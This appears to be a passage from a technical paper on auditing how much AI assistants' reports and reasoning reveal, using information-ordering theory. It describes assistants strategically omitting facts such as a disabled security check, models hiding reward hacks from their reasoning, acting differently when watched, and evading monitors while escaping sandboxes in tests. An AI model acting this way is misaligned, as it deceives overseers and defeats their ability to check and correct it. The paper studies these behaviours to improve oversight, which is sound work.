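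Research on harm has the same difficulty. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm against a chosen default action or policy, which need not be inaction. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) tries to separate harming someone from failing to benefit them. The assistant in the second row fails to provide a benefit, while the one in the third takes away something the human would have had. Under the paper's definition, whether a case counts as harm can depend on the default, and the paper acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about which default is right.

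Sometimes the task suggests a default baseline. When someone asks an agent to review a set of files, they can reasonably expect it to say which ones it skipped, even though they would have learned nothing about any of them without the agent. In this case, the best available report is a better baseline than what the person would have known without the agent.

It is also hard to say what the human would have seen without an assistant that does the work itself. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) discusses three baselines for judging an agent's effects on the world, and we can adapt them to information:

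- The *starting state* is the situation when the agent was deployed. With this baseline, an assistant would get the blame if an unrelated network fault cut off the logs.
- The *inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing throughout. In our example there would have been no installation, and so no log to compare.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline supposes that the agent did nothing in place of its latest action. The assistant would carry out the installation as before but write no report, leaving the human with whatever the machine displayed.

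The last of these seems the most useful for judging a report. An auditor would also have to apply it to every earlier step, because otherwise an assistant that had already disabled logging could pass by adding a few harmless details at the end.

An assistant's report may also affect whether people look things up themselves. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much further to investigate. They measure the quality of the final decision, excluding the cost of investigating. In one of their examples, a treatment helps patients with two of three possible conditions and harms those with the third. Advice can make the person confident enough to skip tests that would have improved the decision, and the average result can then be worse than with no advice.

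Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two states, for the class of investigation costs they consider. With three or more states, decisions can get worse and then better as harmful advice becomes more informative. A report on an installation could also worsen a developer's decisions if it stopped them from opening the full log. An auditor who compared only the signals provided would record a gain and miss the loss, which comes from what the developer no longer checks.

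## What can be said when the ordering is silent?

If neither of two sources is a garbling of the other, we need a further assumption to rank them. We can consider fewer decisions, measure how far each source falls short of the other, loosen the definition of a garbling, or give each source a score. Reports P and Q are a useful test of these methods. P shows an error after half the failures and never after a success, while Q shows an error after every failure and half the successes.

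### Counting fewer decisions

Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, argues that requiring one source to be at least as good as another for every decision is too demanding. Suppose two tools estimate the free space on a disk, which could be any amount. The first tool's error is equally likely to be anything up to 1 gigabyte in either direction, and the second's anything up to 1.5 gigabytes. Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank them, even though the first tool seems better, because adding noise to its estimates can't produce exactly the second tool's error distribution.

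Lehmann proposed considering only *monotone* decision problems. In the version most economists use, the states and actions are ordered, and a higher action that beats a lower one in some state also beats it in every higher state. For example, choosing how large a file to download is monotone in the amount of free space.

We can rank the tools for these problems by matching their readings, as *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2022) describes. Suppose the first tool shows 20 gigabytes. If the true amount is 20, its error is zero, and the matching reading on the second tool is also 20. If the true amount is 20.5, the first tool is 0.5 too low. For the second tool, being 0.75 too low is equally unusual, so the matching reading is 19.75. The first tool counts as more accurate because the matching reading falls as the true amount rises. This test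 assumes that higher readings always make higher true amounts relatively more likely (the *monotone likelihood ratio property*).

Quah and Strulovici (2009), in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, extend Lehmann's result to a wider class of payoffs. They require only that if the highest action in a range is the best one in it, it stays the best in that range in every higher state. Their condition covers some problems about when to stop a process, which the usual condition excludes.

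None of this helps rank P and Q. With two states, yes-or-no choices are enough to test Blackwell's ordering. Börgers shows that we need only those where acting gains something in one particular state and loses something in the other, as running the experiment does. These choices are all monotone if we treat success as the higher state and acting as the higher action, so monotone problems give the same ranking as all problems.

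A narrower restriction does rank P and Q. For these choices, Q is better if, without a report, the human would not run the experiment, and P is better if they would. This holds for any prior that leaves the result uncertain.

With three or more states, more pairs can be ranked if we consider only monotone problems. Liu's monitors X and Y both show their first message least often after deviation 1, more often after honest work, and most often after deviation 2. If deviation 1 means doing less than the instructions allowed and deviation 2 means doing more, the states have a natural order with honest work in the middle, and deciding how tightly to limit the agent's permissions can be a monotone problem.

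Di Tillio and colleagues give a simple test for three states when the possibly better source has two messages. For each message, we divide its probability in one state by its probability in the state below.

| Message | Honest work ÷ deviation 1 | Deviation 2 ÷ honest work |
|---|---|---|
| X, first | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Y, first | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| Y, second | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| X, second | 0.63 | 0.4 |

In both columns, Y's ratios lie between X's, so X is at least as good for every monotone problem with this order. Torgersen's *Monotone Likelihood, Powerfunction Diagrams and Selection* shows that we can compare sources with the monotone likelihood ratio property for monotone problems by taking the states two at a time. This method gives the right answer here, although the auditor went wrong by using it to rank sources for every decision.

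The ranking leaves out an important decision, though, which is whether to let the agent continue. With honest work in the middle of the order, this decision is not monotone, because continuing is right in the middle state and wrong in the other two. Liu used it to show that Y can be better. We could include the decision by moving honest work to one end of the order, but X's chances would then fall and rise again (or rise and fall), so X would lose the likelihood ratio property. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that the restriction to monotone decisions then adds nothing, and X is at least as good as Y only if Y is a garbling of X. An auditor who ranks X above Y has therefore left out the question of whether the agent followed its instructions.

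Orderings like Lehmann's also lose part of Blackwell's theorem. According to *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, if people update by Bayes' rule, no ordering that ranks more pairs than Blackwell's can have its own counterpart to garbling, in the sense of a fixed set of rules for spreading posteriors. *Complementary Information Sources* gives an equivalent definition of Lehmann's ordering in terms of noise, but that noise depends on the state and tends to push messages down in higher states and up in lower ones.

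### Using the human's own decision

We could restrict the decisions further, to the one the human faces. The auditor then reports the change in average payoff. With even odds of success and a loss of 2 from a failed run, replacing P with Q raises the human's average payoff by 0.25. If a failed run loses only 0.5, the same replacement lowers it by 0.125.

This method ranks every pair, but the auditor must know the available actions, the payoffs and the prior. If the auditor is unsure of the payoffs, they must decide how likely each possibility is. Suppose a failed run loses either 0.5 or 2. Q is worth 0.25 either way, while P is worth 0.375 if the loss is 0.5 and nothing if it is 2. P is better on average only if the probability of the smaller loss is more than two thirds.

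If the human knows the stakes and the assistant doesn't, the assistant can let the human choose the report. *Complementary Information Sources* studies people who choose one source from a set after learning what they have to decide. Suppose two colleagues each face a different one of the two losses above. If both must use the same report, their combined payoff is 0.375 with P and 0.5 with Q. If each can choose a report, their combined payoff is 0.625.

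The paper proves that being able to choose from a set of sources is at least as good as having another source, for every decision, if and only if some lottery over the set ranks at least as high as that other source. The lottery picks a source at random and reveals which one it picked. Suppose a log reveals the truth a quarter of the time, marks the cases where it does, and is otherwise right two thirds of the time. Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank this log against either P or Q. But the log is equivalent to tossing a coin between them, so a human who can choose between P and Q never does worse than with the log. The ordering can therefore rank a choice between two reports against a third report, even if it can't rank either of the two against the third.

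### How far does one source fall short?

The statistician Lucien Le Cam made the ordering quantitative in 1964. Instead of asking whether noise can turn source L into source M exactly, he asked how close it can get. The *deficiency* of L relative to M is

δ(L, M) = min_G maxₛ ½ Σᵧ |Σₓ G(y|x) L(x|s) − M(y|s)|.

The inner sum over x is the probability of message y in state s when someone adds noise G to L. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the error in imitating M this way in state s. The deficiency is the error in the worst state, with G chosen to make that error as small as possible. It is zero exactly when M is a garbling of L.

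To find the deficiency of P relative to Q, let *a* be the chance that the noise leaves P's "no error" message unchanged. An "error" message from P proves failure, so the noise should never change it. After a success, the imitation shows "no error" with probability *a*, and Q shows it with probability 1/2. After a failure, the imitation shows it with probability *a*/2, and Q never does. The differences are therefore 1/2 − *a* after a success and *a*/2 after a failure. The larger difference is smallest when the two are equal, at *a* = 1/3, so the deficiency is 1/6. By symmetry, Q's deficiency relative to P is also 1/6.

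The deficiency δ(L, M) limits how much payoff a person can lose by having L instead of M. When payoffs are between 0 and 1, for any plan that uses M, someone with L has a plan that does at most δ(L, M) worse in every state (Mariucci 2016, *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models*, explains this in terms of losses). *Complementary Information Sources* proves that this limit is exact when the prior can vary. Suppose the human gets 1 for correctly saying whether the installation worked, and the chance of failure is two thirds. They average 5/6 with Q and 2/3 with P, a difference of 1/6. If the chance of success is two thirds instead, P is better by the same amount.

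Other payoffs need rescaling. In the logging problem, the human's choice changes the payoff by 1 after a success and by 2 after a failure. With even odds, the human's expected payoff under P can therefore be at most (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2)/6 = 0.25 lower than under Q, and it is exactly 0.25 lower.

We can also fix the prior, as *On Experiments* (2025) does, and average the errors over the states instead of taking the worst. With even odds, the best noise has *a* = 1/2. The error is then 0 after a success and 1/4 after a failure, which averages to 1/8. We can therefore give a tighter guarantee if we know the prior.

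Mariucci notes that exact values of the deficiency are rare and that statisticians usually look for upper bounds instead. Exact values are much easier to find when there are finitely many states and messages, because the auditor can add the error to the earlier linear program and minimise it. The table gives some results.

| Old source | New source | New relative to old | Old relative to new |
|---|---|---|---|
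| 90% log | 82% summary | 0.08 | 0 |
| P | Q | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Perfect log | P | 1/3 | 0 |
| Perfect log | Blank screen | 1/2 | 0 |
| Perfect log | 60% log with server name | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| Perfect log | Server name | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The third column measures what the human has lost. Someone with a blank screen can imitate a perfect log only by tossing a coin, which will be wrong half the time in each state.

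Deficiency has a clear advantage over the interference criterion, as the row for the 60% log with the server name shows. An assistant could avoid meeting that criterion by adding the server's name to an unreliable message. But the name doesn't help anyone imitate the perfect log, so the deficiency is 0.4 with or without it.

The last row shows that deficiency doesn't measure relevance. Replacing the result with the server's name has a deficiency of 1/2. So does replacing the server's name with the result, even though a human waiting to run the experiment would want that change. An auditor who rejected every change with a high deficiency would reject both. The two deficiencies differ only if we leave the server out of the state. The server's name then has a deficiency of 1/2 relative to the result, while the result has a deficiency of 0 relative to the server's name.

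### A looser kind of garbling

Kim and Obara (2026), in *Weighted Garbling*, let the imitator change how often each message appears before adding noise. M is a *weighted garbling* of L if

M(y|s) = Σₓ w(x) G(y|x) L(x|s)

for some noise table G and some non-negative weights w(x), which can depend on the message but not on the state. If every weight is 1, this is an ordinary garbling. Otherwise some weight must exceed 1, and the *size* of the weighted garbling is the smallest possible value of the largest weight.

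Azrieli's pair of sources shows what the size means. One is a report that reveals the truth half the time and otherwise shows "unclear", and the other is the log, which is right 90% of the time. Suppose the human replaces some "unclear" messages, amounting to 12.5% of all cases, with a random guess. They then have a definite message in 62.5% of cases, and it is right 90% of the time (56.25% out of 62.5%). A definite message is then as good as the log, and the chance of getting one is the same in every state. In the other 37.5% of cases, the human can do what they would have done without any source.

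The report is therefore worth at least 62.5% as much as the log in every decision, counting only the improvement over having no source. Kim and Obara prove that this guaranteed fraction is always 1 divided by the size, and that no higher fraction can be guaranteed. The size here is 1.6. The report reaches the minimum when a failed run loses 1, because the human then gains 0.25 from the report and 0.4 from the log. The log has no such guarantee relative to the report. If a failed run loses 10, the human gains 0.25 from the report and nothing from the log.

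With two states and finitely many messages, one source ranks at least as high as another in this ordering if its lowest posterior is at least as low and its highest is at least as high. P and Q still can't be ranked. With even prior odds, P's posteriors for success are 0 and 2/3, while Q's are 1/3 and 1, so P has the lower minimum and Q the higher maximum. Neither guarantees any positive fraction of the other's value, because each is worth nothing in some decision where the other helps.

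The test ignores how often each posterior occurs, which makes it easy to apply but very lenient. A report that reveals the truth once in a thousand installations and is otherwise blank still ranks above the 90% log, although it guarantees only about 0.1% of the log's value. In such cases, the size of the guarantee matters much more than the ranking.

Kim and Obara give conditions under which the ranking suits a patient person who can repeat the same check at no cost while the state keeps changing, and who then makes one irreversible decision. This person can wait for a rare but conclusive message, which isn't an option for someone who has to decide about an installation today.

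### Giving each source a score

For a given prior, we could instead rank every pair of sources by a single number, such as the average amount by which each source reduces entropy. If Blackwell's ordering ranks one source above another, the first reduces entropy by at least as much on average, and the same is true of DeGroot's other measures of uncertainty. These measures can rank the remaining pairs differently, so we need to know the assumptions behind each one.

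We can interpret entropy through bets. Suppose someone can bet on whether the installation worked, at odds that match the prior. Their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, so they would never risk losing everything. At even odds, a perfect log would let them double their money, so they would pay up to half their wealth for it. In general, they would pay up to a fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*) of their wealth for a source that carries *b* bits. For P or Q, which carry 0.31 bits each, that is about 19%.

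In 2013, the economists Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano extended this idea to other investors who are at least as cautious. They ranked sources by the price at which every such investor would reject them, whatever fairly priced investments were available, and proved that this ranking matches the reduction in entropy. A human choosing whether to run an experiment differs from these investors because they can't spread their money across both outcomes.

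Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of uncertainty *valid* if there is a decision problem in which it equals the expected loss from not knowing the state. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it is concave and equals zero for someone who is certain. Anyone who uses a valid measure is therefore implicitly choosing a set of actions and payoffs.

The table applies four valid measures to the reports, assuming even odds of success. In the last two rows, the measure is the expected loss from not knowing the result when choosing whether to run the experiment.

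| Measure of uncertainty | Reduction from P | Reduction from Q | Reduction from a perfect log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, in bits | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Chance of naming the wrong result | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss, if a failed run loses 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss, if a failed run loses 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first two measures treat success and failure symmetrically, so they score P and Q equally. The other two rank P and Q in opposite orders. For any two unranked sources, some pair of valid measures will give opposite rankings, because each source is better than the other for some decision. Scoring two such sources therefore involves a judgement about which decisions matter.

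*Complementary Information Sources* shows that a weighted bundle of decisions is itself a decision problem, whose value is the weighted average of the values of its parts. Choosing the weights for an average of several measures therefore still means assuming what the human cares about.

Frankel and Kamenica also considered scores for each change in belief. To be valid, such a score must be zero when the belief doesn't change, must never be negative, and must have the same expected total from two signals whichever comes first. The distance a belief moves fails the last condition. With even odds, a perfect log moves the human's belief by 0.5, and an 80% log shown afterwards moves it no further. If the 80% log comes first, it moves the belief by 0.3, and the perfect log then moves it by another 0.32 on average. The expected total is then 0.62 instead of 0.5, although the human learns the same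 thing. The squared distance is valid, and its expected total is 0.25 in either order.

### What could an assistant leave out?

If developers train an assistant to score well on one of these measures, it may learn to withhold whatever adds least to its score. Suppose three independent facts describe an installation: whether it worked (a 50% chance), which of two equally likely servers it ran on, and whether the assistant switched off a security check to finish the job (a 1% chance). The assistant knows all three but has room to report only two. The table shows the loss from leaving out each one.

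| Measure | Result | Server | Security check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency, in the worst state | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deficiency, averaged over the actual prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Entropy, in bits | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Payoff from choosing whether to run the experiment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, if a missed security problem costs 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary deficiency gives the three facts equal weight, so an assistant could hide the security check and lose no more than if it left out the server. Entropy and the averaged deficiency are worse here, because a report that omitted the check would rarely mislead anyone. An assistant with a high score on either would name the server and leave out the check.

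If we count only the human's decision about the experiment, the server becomes irrelevant, but so does the security check. The last row adds a second decision. Suppose the human can switch the check back on for free if the assistant reports the problem, but looking for the problem themselves would lower their payoff by 2. Without the report, they expect to lose only 1 by not looking, so they don't look. Including this decision makes the security check the most important of the three facts.

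An assistant trained on a single decision could also exploit the payoff measure by learning to give instructions without reasons. If the advice is always right, a message containing only "run" or "don't run" is worth as much for that decision as the full record. The human would do just as well on that decision, but would have no information for checking the advice or fixing a failure.

The other methods have their own loopholes. If the auditor counts only monotone decisions, an assistant that can choose between Liu's monitors could replace Y with X. The auditor would record an improvement, although X doesn't help the human decide whether to let the agent continue. Under weighted garbling, an assistant could disclose everything in one run in a thousand and nothing in the others, and still rank as high as one that always disclosed everything. An auditor can prevent this by limiting the size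 of the weights. If the score is how far beliefs move, an assistant could raise it by showing a noisy message before the accurate one.

These methods also differ in what the auditor has to know.

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the two information structures | P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone decisions | An order for the states and actions | Unranked |
| The human's own decision | The actions, payoffs and prior | Depends on the payoffs and prior |
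| Deficiency | The scale of the payoffs, to interpret the number | 1/6 in each direction |
| Weighted garbling | Nothing more | Unranked |
| Entropy | The prior | Tied at even odds |

Deficiency needs little extra information and gives a number for every pair, so it is a useful first check when an auditor doesn't know which decisions the human will face. It can show that a loss is small for every decision with payoffs on a given scale. When the deficiency is large, the auditor has to look at particular decisions to learn whether the loss matters.

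A developer who both trains the assistant and chooses those decisions has a reason to choose ones on which it does well. The people who rely on the reports know better what they need to decide, but they may not think to ask about a security check they didn't know the assistant could switch off. An auditor could add decisions that depend on such facts, then draw one from the full list at random after the assistant has written its report. The assistant would then have to write for every decision on the list, though it would still have no reason to report facts that matter only to other decisions.

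## Can the criterion be checked on a real AI system?

In the examples so far, we knew the probability of every signal in every state. With a real assistant, an auditor would have to estimate these probabilities. To test for interference, they would also need to know what else the assistant could have done.

### What an auditor needs

| Requirement | In a test environment | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
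| States whose truth is known | The auditor can set them, for example by breaking half the installations | Often unknown, or known only much later |
| The probability of each signal in each state | Repeated runs give an estimate | Each situation may occur only once |
| The assistant's other options and their effects | The auditor can restore the machine and force a different action | Nobody sees what the other action would have done |
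| The assistant's rule, for the policy level | Repeated runs reveal it for the inputs tested | Users see only a few of its choices, and an update can change it |

Suppose an auditor prepares 1,000 identical machines, sabotages half of them so that the installation will fail, and collects the assistant's reports. This covers the first two rows. For the third, the auditor restores every machine and repeats the runs with logging switched on. Definition 3.2 requires both actions to have exactly the same effect on the state and the payoff, which no number of runs can establish. If the installation works on 497 of the 500 sound machines in both sets of runs, the true success rates could still differ by about a percentage point. The auditor has to decide how large a difference to tolerate, since the definition doesn't include a tolerance.

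Test results are also useful only if the assistant behaves the same way in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

In ordinary use, an auditor could try to infer what people knew from what they did. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) develops a statistical test of this kind, based on Bergemann and Morris's ordering. In the logging problem, if the auditor later learns that the human often ran the experiment after failures, the human probably didn't have a perfect log. But the test assumes that people's choices form an equilibrium, so it can't distinguish a careless human from an uninformed one. It also detects missing information only if people make choices that better-informed people would not.

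### Small errors in the estimates

Blackwell's ordering makes no allowance for sampling error. Suppose a log shows an error 10% of the time after a success, 60% after a repairable failure and 90% after a failure beyond repair. An assistant's summary flips the log's message at random 10% of the time. The summary is therefore a garbling of the log, and it shows an error 18%, 58% and 82% of the time in the three cases.

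Suppose the auditor knows the log's rates exactly but estimates the summary's from 1,000 runs in each state, and gets 18%, 60% and 82%. The first and last figures fit only noise that flips 10% of messages, which would make the middle figure 58%. An error of two points is ordinary for a sample of this size, but it leaves the linear program with no solution, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the summary is not a garbling of the log. With two messages and three states, almost any error has this effect, and more runs make the error smaller but rarely remove it.

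Deficiency is less sensitive to error, because an error of two percentage points can change it by at most 0.02. The auditor can then check whether the deficiency is larger than sampling error would explain.

### Too many possible reports

Free text is harder to handle than a log with two messages. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, so in a test with 1,000 runs, every report will probably be different. If the auditor treats each text as a separate signal, each one appears in only one state, and the reports look as informative as a perfect log even if they consist of random words.

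One solution is to sort the texts into a few categories. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with radiologists' reports on chest X-rays. It used a rule-based tool to label each report positive, negative or uncertain, because the full texts would have been too complex to analyse. But these labels are a garbling of the reports, so we can't infer how two sets of full texts would rank from how their labels rank. For example, if an assistant stopped giving the causes of failures, labels that recorded only success or failure would not change.

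Another solution is to train a program to predict the state from the text, then treat its prediction as the signal. The result depends on the program. Guo and colleagues estimated the value of the information in the X-ray images on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. They got 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with gradient boosting. They also prove that miscalibrated predictions can distort the estimate by at most twice the average calibration error. That limit is 0.052 for gradient boosting, about half the estimate.

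### Too many possible policies

At the policy level, the auditor also has to search through the rules the assistant could have followed. In the software list example, there are about 1,000 possible sets of compatible versions and 1,024 ways to edit the list for each. Even without randomisation, the number of possible rules has more than 3,000 digits. Finding a rule that is more informative and has the same effects proves interference, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that there was none.

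Finding the best joint plan is also hard. Emmons and colleagues note that partially observable assistance games are equivalent to a standard planning model in which this problem is NEXP-hard. Therefore, no method can solve every case in polynomial time.

The auditor can compare two information structures without knowing the best plan, but needs that plan to judge whether interference was justified, because the best plan can include interference, such as removing incompatible software from a list. In a large game, the auditor can only compare the assistant's behaviour with the best plan anyone has found.

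### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this *chain of thought* for signs of misconduct. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

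These figures are percentages of the shortcuts the model took, which Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) calls "reward hacks" (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). So the model mentioned 88.8% of its shortcuts at the start of training and 63.6% at the end.

Let the two states be "shortcut" and "no shortcut", and let the signal be whether the reasoning mentions one. Suppose the model never mentions a shortcut without taking it. Someone with the earlier reasoning could then imitate the later reasoning by keeping each mention with probability 0.636/0.888, or about 0.72, and deleting the rest. The later reasoning is therefore a garbling of the earlier. The earlier reasoning isn't a garbling of the later, because nobody could restore the missing mentions without also adding false ones. The deficiency of the later reasoning relative to the earlier is about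 0.18.

If 10% of solutions used a shortcut, a reader who saw no mention of one should have put the chance of a shortcut at 1.2% at the start and 3.9% at the end.

The model's behaviour also changed, with features associated with shortcuts becoming 26% more common in its solutions. If shortcuts themselves increased by that much, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. If the number of shortcuts had stayed at 100, 36 would have gone unmentioned. Blackwell's ordering measures the loss of information but not the increase in shortcuts.

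The garbling depends on the assumption that the model never mentions a shortcut in a solution that doesn't use one. This may be false, because a model can discuss a shortcut and then decide against it. Suppose that at the start the model mentioned shortcuts in 10% of the solutions that didn't use one. The later reasoning is then a garbling of the earlier reasoning only if that rate was still at least 7.2% at the end. If it fell to 2%, neither is a garbling of the other, because a mention would be stronger evidence of a shortcut than before, while the lack of a mention would be weaker evidence that there was none. The same would be true even if the rate fell from 1 in 1,000 to zero.

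False mentions may also have become rarer. According to the passage, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but its other figures imply that the number of *mentioned shortcuts* fell by only about 10% (1.26 × 0.716 = 0.90). The model may have used fewer such words each time it mentioned a shortcut, which would not affect whether the later reasoning is a garbling. Or it may have stopped discussing shortcuts that it didn't take, in which case the later reasoning might not be a garbling. To find out, an auditor would need to count the mentions in solutions without shortcuts.

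The evidence that the penalty caused the change is better. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. The passage and the post by Dragan and Popa present the case as a warning about training on a model's reasoning, although the run was small and not part of any production model's training.

### Was this interference?

Even if the later reasoning is a garbling of the earlier reasoning, the change is not interference under Definition 3.2. The definition compares equivalent actions open to the same assistant, whereas the two sources here are a model's reasoning at different stages of training, and the later version probably took more shortcuts.

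Under Definition 3.2, the later model also doesn't interfere when it takes a shortcut without mentioning it, because the definition applies to each action separately, and a fixed sentence is no more informative than silence.

The policy-level definition does take into account when the model writes the sentence. A rule that takes the same shortcuts but always mentions them would be strictly more informative than the later model's rule. If the payoff is what users care about, mentioning a shortcut doesn't lower it, so the later model's rule counts as interference. If the payoff is the training reward, the penalty for mentioning shortcuts does lower it, so the two rules are not equivalent and there is no interference.

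### Training from human feedback

Earlier studies of training from human feedback measured whether people were misled. Lang and colleagues designed their own examples, so the probability of each log message in each state is known, which makes a Blackwell comparison easy. But their main measure, overestimation error, depends on the human's beliefs as well as the log.

Emmons et al. cite 2024 experiments by Wen et al. and by Williams et al. as evidence that training on human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. To check whether such training also reduces people's information, an auditor would need reviewers' verdicts on both correct and incorrect answers, from before and after training.

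Suppose reviewers accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones before training, and 92% and 60% afterwards. The later verdicts are a garbling of the earlier ones. If reviewers instead accept 95% of correct answers after training, and still 60% of wrong ones, neither set of verdicts is a garbling of the other. Both results concern only the information reviewers used. To compare the information the answers revealed, the auditor would have to analyse the answers themselves.

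### The value of information in joint decisions

More recent work measures how much an AI's output could improve a person's decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that what usually matters for assistance is the joint value of the AI's signal and the human's, rather than the value of the AI's signal alone. Guo and colleagues measure the value that a source V adds to a person's decisions D as

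R(D and V) − R(D),

where R is the highest average payoff that an ideal decision maker could get from the information in brackets. They assume that any information a person uses will show up in their decisions.

In one experiment, 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Each person saw estimates from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first also used two features that the experimenters had disguised from the participants. By the measure above, the first model's estimates added about 1.8 times as much information as the second's.

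| What the display showed | Reduction in error with the first model | Reduction in error with the second model |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's estimate only | 5.96 points | 6.33 points |
| The estimate and a standard explanation | 5.88 points | 6.22 points |
| The same, with features that added new information highlighted | 6.94 points | 5.31 points |

Across all three displays, the more informative model reduced errors slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. That model had a clear advantage only when the display highlighted the features that added new information.

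Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. An AI's predictions carried about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgements carried about 15%. The judgements people made after seeing the AI's predictions carried only about 30%. An auditor who ranked only the information on the screen would not have noticed how little of it people used.

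These percentages depend on a particular payoff function, so they don't give a Blackwell ranking. With two states, an auditor can get a Blackwell ranking by repeating the calculation for every yes-or-no choice. Guo and colleagues did this for five AI models that diagnose heart problems from chest X-rays. They used 12,229 images held out from training, determined from blood tests which patients had heart problems, and varied the break-even probability in steps of 0.01. VisionTransformer was the most informative model at every step, and Inception-v3 was the least informative.

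An auditor could use the same method to compare two versions of an assistant's report on cases with known outcomes. But the X-ray ranking is based on estimates, and some of the models performed almost equally well, so their order might change with a new sample. Inception-v3 gave a patient with heart problems a higher score than a patient without them 76% of the time, compared with 77% for two of the others.

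### How much a model's reasoning reveals

Developers often use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the extent to which monitors can catch a system. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly as how well we can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This broader definition is close to Blackwell's framework, with the system's behaviour as the state and the evidence as the signal. However, most published measurements cover something narrower.

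OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models solve problems better without written reasoning as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to its architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

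These measures help with one of the auditor's requirements, because they suggest which less informative options a model has, but they don't show how often it uses them. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out every step. For a Blackwell comparison, researchers would need to choose a fact the model might hide, such as whether it took a shortcut, and record how often each version's reasoning reveals it.

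AISI's tests also measure what models can do without written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave certain content out of their reasoning, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

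Another AISI test comes closer to measuring what a monitor can detect. Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs. Mythos refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

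The 45% figure combines the model's skill at escaping with the monitor's failure to detect it, and it leaves out attempts that failed without triggering an alarm. For a Blackwell comparison, we would need to know how often the monitor raises an alarm during *all* escape attempts and during ordinary work. We would need the second rate because a monitor that raised an alarm in every run would catch every escape, but its alarms would give us no information about which runs contained one.

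A monitor that gives each run a suspicion score provides more information, because the auditor can set the alarm at any score. Each setting has a rate of missed escapes and a rate of false alarms. Mu and colleagues explain that, with two states, one source is at least as informative as another exactly when, for every test based on the second, some test based on the first does at least as well on both error rates. An auditor could therefore compare two versions of a model, as seen by a given monitor, by running both on the same tasks, plotting the two error rates for every setting and checking whether one version's curve is never worse than the other's. This would compare only the monitor's scores, and a better monitor might find evidence in the model's actions that this one missed.

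Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to make a model's reasoning more informative by rewarding the model for reasoning that has high mutual information with its output. They tested this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In other models, the method helped monitors predict unsafe responses from the reasoning. Higher mutual information doesn't guarantee a higher rank in Blackwell's ordering, and the output may not reveal everything an auditor wants to know, such as whether the model took a shortcut. An auditor could check whether the new reasoning ranks higher for predicting unsafe responses by comparing the monitors' error curves before and after the training.
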